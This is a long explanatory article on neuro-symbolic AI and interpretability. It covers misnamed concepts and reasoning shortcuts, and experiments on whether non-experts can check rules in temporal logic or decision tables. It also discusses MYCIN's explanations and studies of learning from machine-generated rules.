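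The evidence for leakage is more indirect. In one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse, which suggests that the predicted values contained information the names didn't cover. Bortolotti and colleagues found a similar gap in a bottleneck model trained with full concept labels. It scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of digit pair when it used its own concept values, but its second stage scored only 0.88 when they gave it the true digits. Leakage would produce such a gap, but so would a second stage that had learned the rule imperfectly. Neither result shows how often leakage occurs.

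### Labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If people mark the pedestrians and red lights in the training images, training penalizes the car's network whenever it confuses them. Marking every concept in every image is expensive, so many developers of neuro-symbolic systems advertise that their systems don't need it. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible enough network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. In their overview, labelling concepts prevented all shortcuts in the digit tasks and two tasks with simple shapes, but not in the driving task.

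Choosing carefully which symbols to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four kinds of digit image, which stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules say that the first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight ways of assigning the digits fit these rules. Labelling the first image as 0 leaves two, and labelling the second as 1 leaves one. Less favourable tasks may require a label for every symbol that is in doubt. A related method gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new images by their similarity to these. In theory, this works as well as full labelling if the concepts form clearly separate groups, but it also failed to prevent every shortcut in the driving task.

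Companies can also have another AI model write the labels. Marra and colleagues caution that the new system may then inherit that model's misunderstandings, so the accuracy of the names still depends on a neural network, now the one that wrote the labels.

Labelled concepts are not always enough. When Bortolotti and colleagues added full concept labels to the experiment with the missing pairs of digits, the score on those pairs rose from 0.01 to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the second stage also received examples of true digits with their correct answers. With the labels alone, the digits had the right names, but the model had learned a rule that used them wrongly.

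An alternative to labelling concepts is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. If the network has to get both the ordinary rule and the ambulance's emergency rule right, it can no longer confuse a red light with a pedestrian, because the ambulance ignores red lights but stops for pedestrians. This reduces the 27 possible descriptions of the road to four. The light's colour remains uncertain when a pedestrian is present, since both vehicles have to stop either way. The developers would also need a large collection of emergency drives with the correct actions.

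The choice of additional task matters. Marconato and colleagues return to the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and also ask whether the first digit is larger. That eliminates some wrong readings but leaves others. They recommend adding the product instead, and say that only the intended reading then fits. This is not quite true for those two examples, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. An example with two 5s would rule out the swap.

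Some remedies require neither labels nor new tasks. Developers can reward the network for using all its symbols equally often, for keeping enough information to redraw the image, or for giving the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image. In tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, none of these, alone or combined, improved the match between symbols and names in the odd-or-even task. Using altered copies did stop the network from merging different digits, but digits that are kept apart can still get the wrong names.

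### Flagging the doubtful symbols

If developers can't remove the fault, they can try to warn people about it. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, in which developers train several networks that all give correct answers but are pushed to disagree about the concepts. One network might take pedestrians for red lights and another red lights for pedestrians, while all of them recognise green lights because the rule allows only one meaning for that concept. Averaging the networks' predictions gives high confidence for "green light" and low confidence for "red light" and "pedestrian". Five to ten networks are enough in practice, though training them takes more computation than training one.

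Such a warning would be valuable because ordinary neuro-symbolic systems are often very confident about concepts they have got wrong. Many also can't represent the right kind of uncertainty. Suppose a system has established that there is either a red light or a pedestrian, but not which. If it treats the two concepts as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to there being neither, which implies that it should sometimes drive on. To represent "one or the other", it has to model the two concepts jointly.

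Uncertainty estimates help people decide which symbols to label, though they don't correct any symbol themselves. Experiments that Marconato and colleagues cite needed fewer labels when the estimates guided this choice. But an ordinary passenger who saw a display showing "red light 50%, pedestrian 50%" might reasonably conclude that the camera was dirty, when in fact the training never established what the two terms mean.

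### Naming the symbols after training

Some researchers let the network form its own symbols and name them later. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, did this with noughts and crosses. They trained their system on boards made of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each cross, a 1 for each nought and a 2 for each blank. Each board was labelled only by whether crosses had won. After training, the researchers named each of the network's three output units according to which images activated it. The best version of the system recovered the complete, correct rule for winning in four of 30 training runs.

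This worked because there were only three kinds of image and the network distinguished them. Marconato and colleagues explain that naming the symbols afterwards can correct swapped labels, such as when a network consistently calls 4s "8" and 8s "4". It doesn't help if the network uses one symbol for two concepts, because no single name fits both.

In larger networks, a name can match only loosely what a neuron responds to. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied the 64 neurons in a layer near the end. For each neuron, a reasoning program compared images that activated it strongly with images that hardly did, and searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a name that separated the two groups. The researchers then tested each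 name on new photographs from Google Images. Fourteen neurons never responded, and the tests confirmed the names of 20 of the other 50.

A reader can learn very little from even a confirmed name. The neuron called "building" responded strongly to 89% of the new photographs of buildings, but also to 72% of the other photographs. If one photograph in ten shows a building, then out of 1,000 photographs the neuron will respond to 89 of the 100 with buildings and about 650 of the 900 without. About 12% of the photographs it responds to will show a building, hardly more than the 10% expected without looking at the neuron. The neuron called "cross walk" did better, responding to 89% of the photographs of crosswalks and 29% of the others, but by the same calculation its name would be right only about a quarter of the time.

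To address this problem, Dalal and colleagues propose attaching an error margin to each name, so that users learn how likely the named thing is to be present. This is more honest than giving the name alone, but it makes the display harder to use, because a label such as "building (12%)" explains little. They expected the problem, because one neuron often carries only part of a piece of information, and groups of neurons might support better names.

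### What a non-expert has to go on

Marconato and colleagues expect even researchers to assume that names and meanings match, because they do in ordinary logic programs, where a person defines every symbol. But a developer who suspects a mismatch can collect labelled images and count the errors for each concept, or train a second network and compare the two. A non-expert can't run these checks and has to rely on the name.

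A non-expert can sometimes catch the fault, but only if they see the input and the concept values together and know the subject. The passenger who sees "red light" on the display while a child crosses an empty road knows something is wrong, and an employee can check whether an email asks for a password. But a patient can't check whether an x-ray shows a bone spur, and the small supplier whose invoices go to the fraud folder never sees the filter's concepts.

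Leakage is harder to catch. The employee in the password example sees a correct value for both emails, so she can't detect it by comparing the name with the message.

Misnamed symbols can also make some tests of understanding give misleading results. Someone who believes the names will predict the ordinary car's behaviour perfectly, because "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" describes its decisions in every case, and an experimenter would conclude that the system is understandable. The same person would wrongly predict that the ambulance stops for pedestrians. A prediction test can expose the fault only if it includes situations in which the true and false meanings lead to different actions.

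No experiment seems to have tested directly whether non-experts notice misnamed symbols. The studies of shortcuts described here compared models with labelled data. Dalal and colleagues recruited people online to check their error margins and to judge how meaningful the names were, but did not test whether a wrong name misled anyone. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which more than a third of the participants shown badly shifted heatmaps agreed that they understood the AI. But heatmaps have no names, and a familiar word might make people either more trusting or quicker to notice a mismatch.

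The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Two groups would see cars that make identical decisions, but one group's car would have accurate symbols while the other's would mistake pedestrians for red lights. Both groups would then predict what the ambulance does.

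## Whether non-experts can check a system by reading its rules

If a system's symbols are accurately named and its rules determine what it does, someone who wants to know whether it is safe can read the rules and look for anything harmful they permit. Many engineers write a robot's rules in formal logic partly for this reason, and call the result interpretable. Very few have tested whether other people can find the faults in those rules.

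### Checking a robot's rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) ran such a test in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, at the MIT laboratory that also conducted the Hanabi experiments. Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems.

The robot in the experiment plays capture the flag on a grid. It has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Its rules are in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time to ordinary logic. The operator F, for "finally", requires something to be true at some moment in a given period, and G, for "globally", requires it to be true throughout the period. A simple rule of this kind might be:

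F[0,30] (the robot is home with the flag) and G[0,20] (the robot is at least two squares from every red player)

In words, the rule requires the robot to get home with the flag within the first 30 steps and to stay at least two squares from the red players throughout the first 20. The robot may take any route that meets these conditions. The rule is faulty because a robot could run into a red player on step 25, which loses the game, and still satisfy the rule by continuing home by step 30.

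For each case, participants saw a starting map and a rule and chose one of three answers: the rule guarantees a win, no route can satisfy it, or it permits a route that loses. After an introduction with practice questions and feedback, they judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%. Random guessing would give 33%, but approving every rule without reading it would give about 50%, because half the rules in the collection were sound.

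The rules came in three formats: the formula itself, English text and a decision tree. The text version replaced every symbol with words, put each condition on its own line and indented the conditions to show which belonged together. Participants liked it best, and several said it was closer to natural language. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

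Participants also tended to approve rules whether or not they were sound. They were right more often than wrong about sound rules, but the reverse was true for rules that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. For example, a robot that walks safely home in 15 steps obeys the rule above and wins, but this doesn't show what could happen at step 25. In a safety check, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous rule through.

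Training helped only a little. Familiarity with formal methods had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of correct answers. Trained participants were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Untrained participants were slightly less confident about their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to help identify those answers in practice.

Siu and colleagues also searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed temporal logic made a system readable to people. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the 25 built such research into its method or had anyone other than its authors read the rules. Siu told MIT News that researchers reject accuracy claims made without figures but had been less strict about interpretability claims. Some engineers had taken the question more seriously. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based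 Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson used aerospace specifications to test how six design features of such languages affected readers.

### How far the result reaches

The task was hard because participants had to consider every route a rule permitted. Checking whether one particular route obeys the rule takes less work. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged single sequences of events, and found higher scores. But those participants already knew temporal logic and had only two answers to choose from. Even they had more trouble recognising a sequence that broke the rule than one that followed it.

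Participants had also never done this kind of work and had only a short introduction. People who check real robots would know the machine and its surroundings, and would have more to lose from a mistake. But the rules in the experiment had only 17 to 49 symbols, and most real robots would need longer rules.

A more important limit for the claim about symbols is that every participant had rules to read, so the experiment can't show how much better or worse people would have done with an opaque robot. Given only the starting map, they would have had to guess. The experiment does show that people given rules that looked readable still fell far short of the level a safety check requires.

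The same laboratory tried to improve on these results in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They simplified the game, so that the robot only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, and reduced the choice to two answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to support each answer by drawing routes on the map. They needed three routes that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one group, software also checked whether each route obeyed the rule.

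Of the 55 people who took part, those who only read the rules were right 62% of the time. Those who drew routes were right 66% of the time without feedback and 67% with it, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These figures exclude eight people who gave up, four of whom had only read the rules.

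The overall score of 65% is a smaller improvement on the earlier 45% than it looks, because people chose between two answers instead of three. If people either know the answer or guess blindly, they knew it in about 18% of cases in the earlier study and 30% in the follow-up. This model is crude, and the follow-up used longer rules (43 to 97 symbols), but both figures are too low to reassure someone who has to work next to the robot.

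The routes that people drew help to explain why the exercise failed. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. Drawing correct routes didn't reliably help. When a rule was faulty, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They may have found three winning routes, since a faulty rule may permit thousands of those and only a few that lose. One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting those who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

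In the follow-up, whether a rule was sound no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and neither did familiarity with formal methods. The tendency to approve faulty rules may therefore depend on the task, but accuracy was low in both studies.

People can do much better with a different task and a good interface. *ASQ-IT*, the system in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), lets users ask about a self-driving car's behaviour by filling in a form. For example, they can look for moments when the car starts behind another car and ends up in front. The software translates the form into temporal logic and shows matching video clips. Participants with no training in logic interpreted and wrote such queries with few mistakes, and they improved as they went along. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the part of the form that restricts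 what may happen in between. This shows that non-experts can use temporal logic for narrow questions. However, users see only the behaviour they ask about, and they may not think to ask about the dangerous behaviour.

### Tables, trees and lists

Rules about time are unusually difficult, and most symbolic components use plainer ones. Consider the email filter with four ordered rules, where the employee had to read the rules before and after the one that applied. The same filter fits into a decision table:

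| Sender in address book | Asks for a password | Address does not match | Contains a link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | any | let through |
| no | no | any | any | let through |
| no | yes | yes | any | stop |
| no | yes | no | yes | stop |
| no | yes | no | no | let through |

Every email matches exactly one row, so the employee can find the row for her email and ignore the others. She can also see that the link makes no difference if the address doesn't match.

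*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with other formats by having people answer questions about credit scoring. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reports that people using the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than people using decision trees or two kinds of written rules. The participants had little experience with such models, so the result is more relevant to non-experts than most findings.

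Tables are not always best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, people simulated investment strategies better with a tree than with a table. In another, indented if-then-else text worked better than either trees or tables when people had to find the conditions that matched a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people read rules faster and more accurately when each rule stood alone than when each applied only if the earlier ones had failed. This finding fits the email example, where the order of the rules caused the confusion.

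*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a small experiment that compared rules with a neural network, which the capture-the-flag studies did not do. Participants worked through five prompts with a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network. They finished faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. This supports choosing rules over networks when people have to follow the computation by hand. But few people would do this with a network, and a system that is quicker to follow may still have faults that nobody notices.

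### Length and new terms

A designer can try to make rules easier to read by shortening them, repeating fewer conditions, or naming a combination of conditions that keeps coming up. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of each change in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied aliens and worked out which food or medicine suited each one. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. One rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants spices.

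Participants answered three types of question:

- Which food or medicine will the system recommend?
- Does a given recommendation fit the rules?
- Would the answer change if one fact about the alien changed?

People took only about one second longer to answer correctly for each additional line of rules, but about six seconds longer for each additional defined concept. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no clear difference.

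Naming repeated phrases slowed participants down, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues expected. If several rules mention "nodding and sunny", a designer can repeat the phrase in each rule or define it once as "cheerful" and use that name instead. Participants took about 8 seconds longer with the names in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medical one. They had to find the definition, work out whether it applied and then return to the rules. Symbolic components depend on names, and many designers use names to make a long rule look simpler. The names in the experiment were new to participants, so the delay may disappear with a concept that readers already know, such as "asks for a password".

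None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, which is encouraging for rules of up to ten lines. But the findings describe only people who had already shown that they could use such rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the results of 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, though many of those may have been hurrying to get paid.

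The type of question affected people's performance more than the format did. People were less accurate, and usually slower, when asked whether a change would alter the answer than when asked to predict a recommendation. The small supplier whose invoices go to the fraud folder needs an answer to the harder kind of question, because she wants to know what to change.

Shorter rules aren't always more convincing, either. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* mentions an experiment with 390 participants that challenged the idea that people accept rule sets because they are simple. A longer rule may seem better supported because it lists more reasons. A designer who picks the version users like best could therefore choose rules that take longer to check.

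### What MYCIN's explanations left out

Working systems are much larger than ten lines of rules about aliens, and the best historical evidence on them comes from expert systems such as MYCIN, which applied rules collected from specialists. Edward Shortliffe and others developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s. It used about 500 rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics.

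MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It looked for rules for identifying it, checked their conditions, and prompted the doctor for any facts it couldn't infer. If the doctor replied to a question with "why", MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions already established. A second "why" displayed the rule that needed the first one's conclusion, and so on up to the original goal. After a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that had produced it.

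MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they displayed the same rules that the system executed, so they had none of the weaknesses of a surrogate model. The people who wrote the rules had also defined the symbols, so MYCIN should have been understandable from its rules if any symbolic system was.

When William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the rules could leave out the medical reasons behind them. He described the problem in "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" (1983). One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. A student who asked how MYCIN had ruled out the drug would see that rule and the child's age, but not the reason for the rule. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so the rule did not include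 it.

A reader can see that MYCIN followed its rule, but without the reason for the rule she can't judge whether it is right. She can't tell why the age limit is eight and not twelve, or when to make an exception, for instance if a child might die without the drug and stained teeth would be a minor harm by comparison. An infectious disease specialist could supply the reason from memory, but a patient would have to look it up or trust the rule's author.

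Clancey also found reasoning hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule about meningitis first checked whether the patient was over 17 and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. But a reader saw only two conditions joined by "and", and nothing in the rule showed that the first determined whether to ask about the second. In a later program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleagues wrote the strategy for reaching a diagnosis as separate rules, so that the program could explain the strategy too.

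The "why" and "how" commands dealt with MYCIN's size by showing a few rules at a time. This is enough for a doctor who wants to follow one diagnosis, but checking the whole program means reading all 500 rules and working out how they interact. Other expert systems grew much larger. XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to put together customers' orders, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported at the time that it was becoming harder to modify. Its maintainers were specialists, so an ordinary user would have had little hope of checking the rules.

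### Proofs that nobody can read

If a system has too many rules to read, a computer can sometimes check them instead. Mathematicians accept some proofs because a computer has checked them. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

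The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it. Each step is explicit, symbolic and simple enough to check by hand, and a separate program confirmed that the steps were correct. But the proof gives none of the insight that a good two-page argument would give into why the limit is 7,825.

A computer can often confirm that a system meets its stated requirements, but a person must still decide whether those requirements match what people want. Hurley and colleagues call the first task verification and the second validation. Even if a computer proved that the capture-the-flag robot always obeys its rule, the robot could still run into a red player on step 25. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements,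 not to errors in carrying them out.

In the game, a computer could do both jobs, because winning has an exact definition. The experimenters used the game so that every question had a correct answer. For a delivery robot, someone would first have to define what it means to "watch out for nearby cyclists", and no proof based on that definition would reveal a mistake in it. So people can't leave validation entirely to a computer, though they may not need to do it by reading formulas.

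### Judging examples instead of formulas

Most people can't write a rule that says exactly what they want from a robot, but they can often watch what it does and say whether that was acceptable. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants conveyed how objects should be arranged, both by demonstrating it and by stating a rule. The researchers compared the results with 12 formulas they had used to create some initial demonstrations. Software that inferred a rule from the participants' demonstrations recovered each formula in 74 to 100% of cases. The rules participants stated matched six of the 12 formulas less than 10% of the time. Participants also tended to disagree that their stated rule captured what they meant.

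People can use the same approach to check a rule that a computer has written. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts with several candidate rules for the same request. It looks for concrete cases that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them to the user to judge. The tool discards a candidate after it conflicts with two of the user's judgments, so that one mistake by the user doesn't eliminate the right rule.

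Suppose someone wants a red light to come on exactly once, but writes the faulty rule "at some point the light is on, and after that it stays off". The fault is hard to see because the rule seems to describe a single flash. The tool could show a light that comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off. The rule accepts this example because the light stays off after the second flash, but anyone who counts the flashes will reject the example.

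In two of their experiments, one group chose among the candidate rules by reading them, while another judged examples and never saw the rules. Each group had 50 people. The tasks were patterns for recognising text, such as a valid date, and policies about who may do what with a document:

| Task | Correct after reading the rules | Correct after judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words made of the letters a and b | 22% | 72% |
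| Times of day | 62% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 66% |
| Names of variables in a program | 50% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 70% |
| Access to students' grades | 46% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 64% |

People who judged examples scored higher than people who read the rules in all seven tasks, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. Another group judged examples while also seeing the rules, and did no better or worse than those who judged examples alone. In the date task, every candidate was faulty, so the right answer was to reject them all, but most people who read the rules picked one. Thirteen of the rule readers used such patterns regularly, and none of them got both the date task and the a-and-b word task right.

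Prasad and colleagues also gave temporal-logic problems, including the one about the red light, to people who weren't expected to know the logic. After judging examples, 56% reached the correct formula. In two earlier studies, people trained in temporal logic wrote formulas for the same problems, and 43% and 44% of those formulas were correct. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the correct formula was always among the tool's candidates, while the trained people had to write it themselves. The novices also had programming experience and some familiarity with basic logic.

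*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes another method, which searches through up to 5.1 million formulas without needing a list of candidates from a language model. In the paper's example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. The software's current guess requires only that a delivery comes at some point after each pickup, so the software asks whether the robot may pick up two objects and then make a delivery. The user says no, which rules out the guess. With one hint in plain language, the software reaches the intended rule after 16 such judgements.

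Across 20 test rules with no restrictions on the order of events, the software needed about 16 judgements on average, ten of them about randomly chosen examples. On its most thorough setting, it found the intended rule or an equivalent one every time. But Roy and Huang used a simulated user who never made a mistake, and they list a study with real people as future work. Mistakes matter because the software permanently discards every formula that conflicts with an answer. If a person judges each example correctly 95% of the time, they have a 44% chance of getting all 16 right. A version for real users would need some tolerance for error, like the two-strike rule that Prasad and colleagues used.

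Carefully chosen examples are also much better than random ones at revealing rare faults. Roy and Huang tried a faster setting of their software, which chose the wrong rule 135 times in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. Sixty random examples exposed three of these wrong rules, and 300 exposed 21. The rules that went undetected were wrong about at most 0.2% of the robot's possible routes. At that rate, someone who watched 60 ordinary runs would have at most an 11% chance of seeing the fault.

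Symbolic rules have an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone reading them. For some logics, a program can find a case on which two rules disagree, or prove that there is none. Nobody can do this reliably for two large neural networks, so a person who checks a network by watching it may never see the case that shows how it differs from what they expect.

Misnamed symbols can still mislead the person who judges the examples. If a network sometimes mistakes a dropped parcel for a delivery, the user in Roy and Huang's example will see only the word "deliver" and approve. Video clips, like those in *ASQ-IT*, would let her see the parcel fall.

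## Whether explanations built from rules teach people anything

To check the capture-the-flag robot, people had to think through everything its temporal-logic rules allowed, and most did badly. Learning from a rule is a more modest aim. An employee who reads why the filter stopped one fraudulent email might recognise the next one herself.

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, turned this idea into a standard in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three grades:

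- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone.

Most neural networks meet only the weak standard, however accurate they are. A system that prints its learned rules meets the strong standard, even if nobody can use them. Only the ultra-strong standard requires an experiment with people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that meeting the ultra-strong standard should be a central objective for AI systems that do scientific research, because people need to build on what these systems discover.

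### How to measure what people learn

The measure is a subtraction:

explanatory effect = mean score of people shown the machine's explanation − mean score of people who learn from examples alone

Experimenters randomly divide people into two groups. Both study examples, but only one sees the explanation, and then everyone answers new questions without the study material. Suppose 50 employees study some sorted emails and then sort 70% of new ones correctly, while 50 others who also read the filter's rules sort 82% correctly. The explanatory effect is 82 − 70 = 12 percentage points. If the rules are so complicated that the second group sorts only 61% correctly, the effect is −9 percentage points, which means reading the rules made the employees worse at sorting.

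This number is unreliable when the groups are small. If employees' scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, chance alone would usually make the averages of two groups of 50 differ by about 4 points, and those of two groups of ten by about 9. A measured difference of −9 in the smaller experiment would therefore be very weak evidence of a real effect.

### Learning rules from examples and facts

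Most research on this measure uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces rules instead of weights. An ILP system receives background facts, examples and usually counterexamples. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the examples and none of the counterexamples.

Suppose a program is told that Jake is the father of John and Alice, John is the father of Harry, and Alice is the mother of Ted. It has to learn a relation that holds between Jake and Harry and between Jake and Ted, but not between Jake and John. The rule "X is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y" covers Harry but not Ted. A second rule, "X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y", covers Ted, and neither rule covers John. The program has now learned the definition of a grandfather without being given the word.

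Defining a great-grandparent this way takes eight rules, since each of the three links can be a father or a mother. Some ILP programs shorten the list by inventing a concept that means "father or mother". A person would call it "parent", but the program gives it a name such as p1. Once p1 is defined, great-grandparent takes only one more rule, with three p1 links.

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether invented concepts help readers. They gave 78 cognitive science students programs for four family relations and asked seven questions about each. The invented concept made no reliable difference. The strongest sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program when "father" and "mother" also had meaningless names, but this could have been chance. The result fits Lage and colleagues' experiment with aliens, in which new terms slowed readers down.

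Familiar names for the basic facts did help. Students who worked out what a program defined also scored much higher. For the "ancestor" program, those who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. But the students who found the right name may have done so because they already understood the program. Telling students to think of a name first did not raise their scores.

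### A rule that one student in 22 found alone

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues applied Michie's standard directly. They disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry, replacing people with codes, then gave 43 undergraduates examples and asked which combinations were "exothermic". An ILP program called Metagol had learned the correct rules from the same examples.

Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rules themselves, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly, which rose to 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rules. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since they were taking a similar test for the second time. The 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33. Comparing them with the students who failed to find the rules gives an explanatory effect of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions,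 or 37 percentage points. Including the student who found the rules alone and got full marks lowers the effect to about 33 points, which is still very large.

The low starting score makes the effect look somewhat bigger than it is. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no questions about whether a relation held, so guessing would have produced about 2.5 correct answers on those alone. Some students probably did not guess until they had a rule to apply.

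*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, but all the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language Metagol uses for its rules. The experiment shows that people who can already read the notation can learn from the rules. For later trials, researchers translated the rules into ordinary language and recruited people without that background.

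### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked for both harm and benefit from explanations in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Their ILP program learned to win at noughts and crosses. Its rules use the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

Ai and colleagues first tried the explanations on undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. The adults knew noughts and crosses too well to improve much, and the pupils seem to have found the explanations overwhelming. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses,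 but the resemblance is hard to see.

The analysis covered 58 of the 90 online workers, all with middling scores at the start, with 29 in each of two groups. Everyone practised on nine positions and found out which moves were right. One group also got explanations in words and pictures. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

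| Position | Rule behind the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete an island or a set of resources | None found |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then go on to make two pairs after the opponent blocks it | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues attribute the first two results to how much effort each rule saves. Suppose five territories are free and a player can win in two moves. Without the rule, she may have to imagine five moves, four replies to each and three moves after that, or up to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences. With the rule, she looks at five moves and counts the pairs after each. The one-move rule saves her no effort, because she would look for a winning territory anyway.

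The researchers count the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board, and working out a single move takes 34. They predict that an explanation won't help if following it takes at least as many symbols as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game.

By this count the three-move rule saves effort too, so its failure needs another explanation. Ai and colleagues propose that people can only learn rules up to a certain length. They model learning as a search through all the rules a person could form. In their program, each line of a rule follows one of four templates with up to three slots, and each slot can hold one of two terms, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible lines. There are then 1,024 possible two-line rules, about a million four-line rules, and 34 billion seven-line rules.

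The three-move rule takes seven lines to write out in full. Ai and colleagues concluded from participants' descriptions of their own strategies that the online workers could handle about two lines and a group of university students about four. Nobody described the three-move strategy well. A player who remembers only "make one pair" has forgotten the part of the rule that makes the move worthwhile.

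This account is plausible, but Ai and colleagues use the limits to explain the same experiment they estimated them from. The evidence of harm also comes mainly from 29 online workers. The student group started with 13 people, and its results varied too much to confirm or contradict the finding.

### The order of the lessons

If people can't learn a long rule at once, a teacher can split it up. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, with two tasks in which people arranged fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. In the merging task, they combined two rows that were already in order. In the sorting task, they ordered one jumbled row, which people can do by merging single fruits into pairs and then the pairs into longer rows.

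The analysis covered 79 online workers and excluded people whose scores on a reasoning test were far from the average. Those who learned merging before sorting did significantly better on the final sorting test than those who learned the tasks in the opposite order, which supports teaching the simpler part first. But the merging-first group took that test right after their sorting lesson, while the other group did the merging task in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that memory may have contributed to the difference.

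Half of the participants also saw explanations of merging based on an ILP program's rules. For example, a picture and a sentence showed that fruit C went before fruit B because it was lighter. These explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because the rules describe the simplest way to merge and so save no effort. But each combination of lesson order and explanation had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

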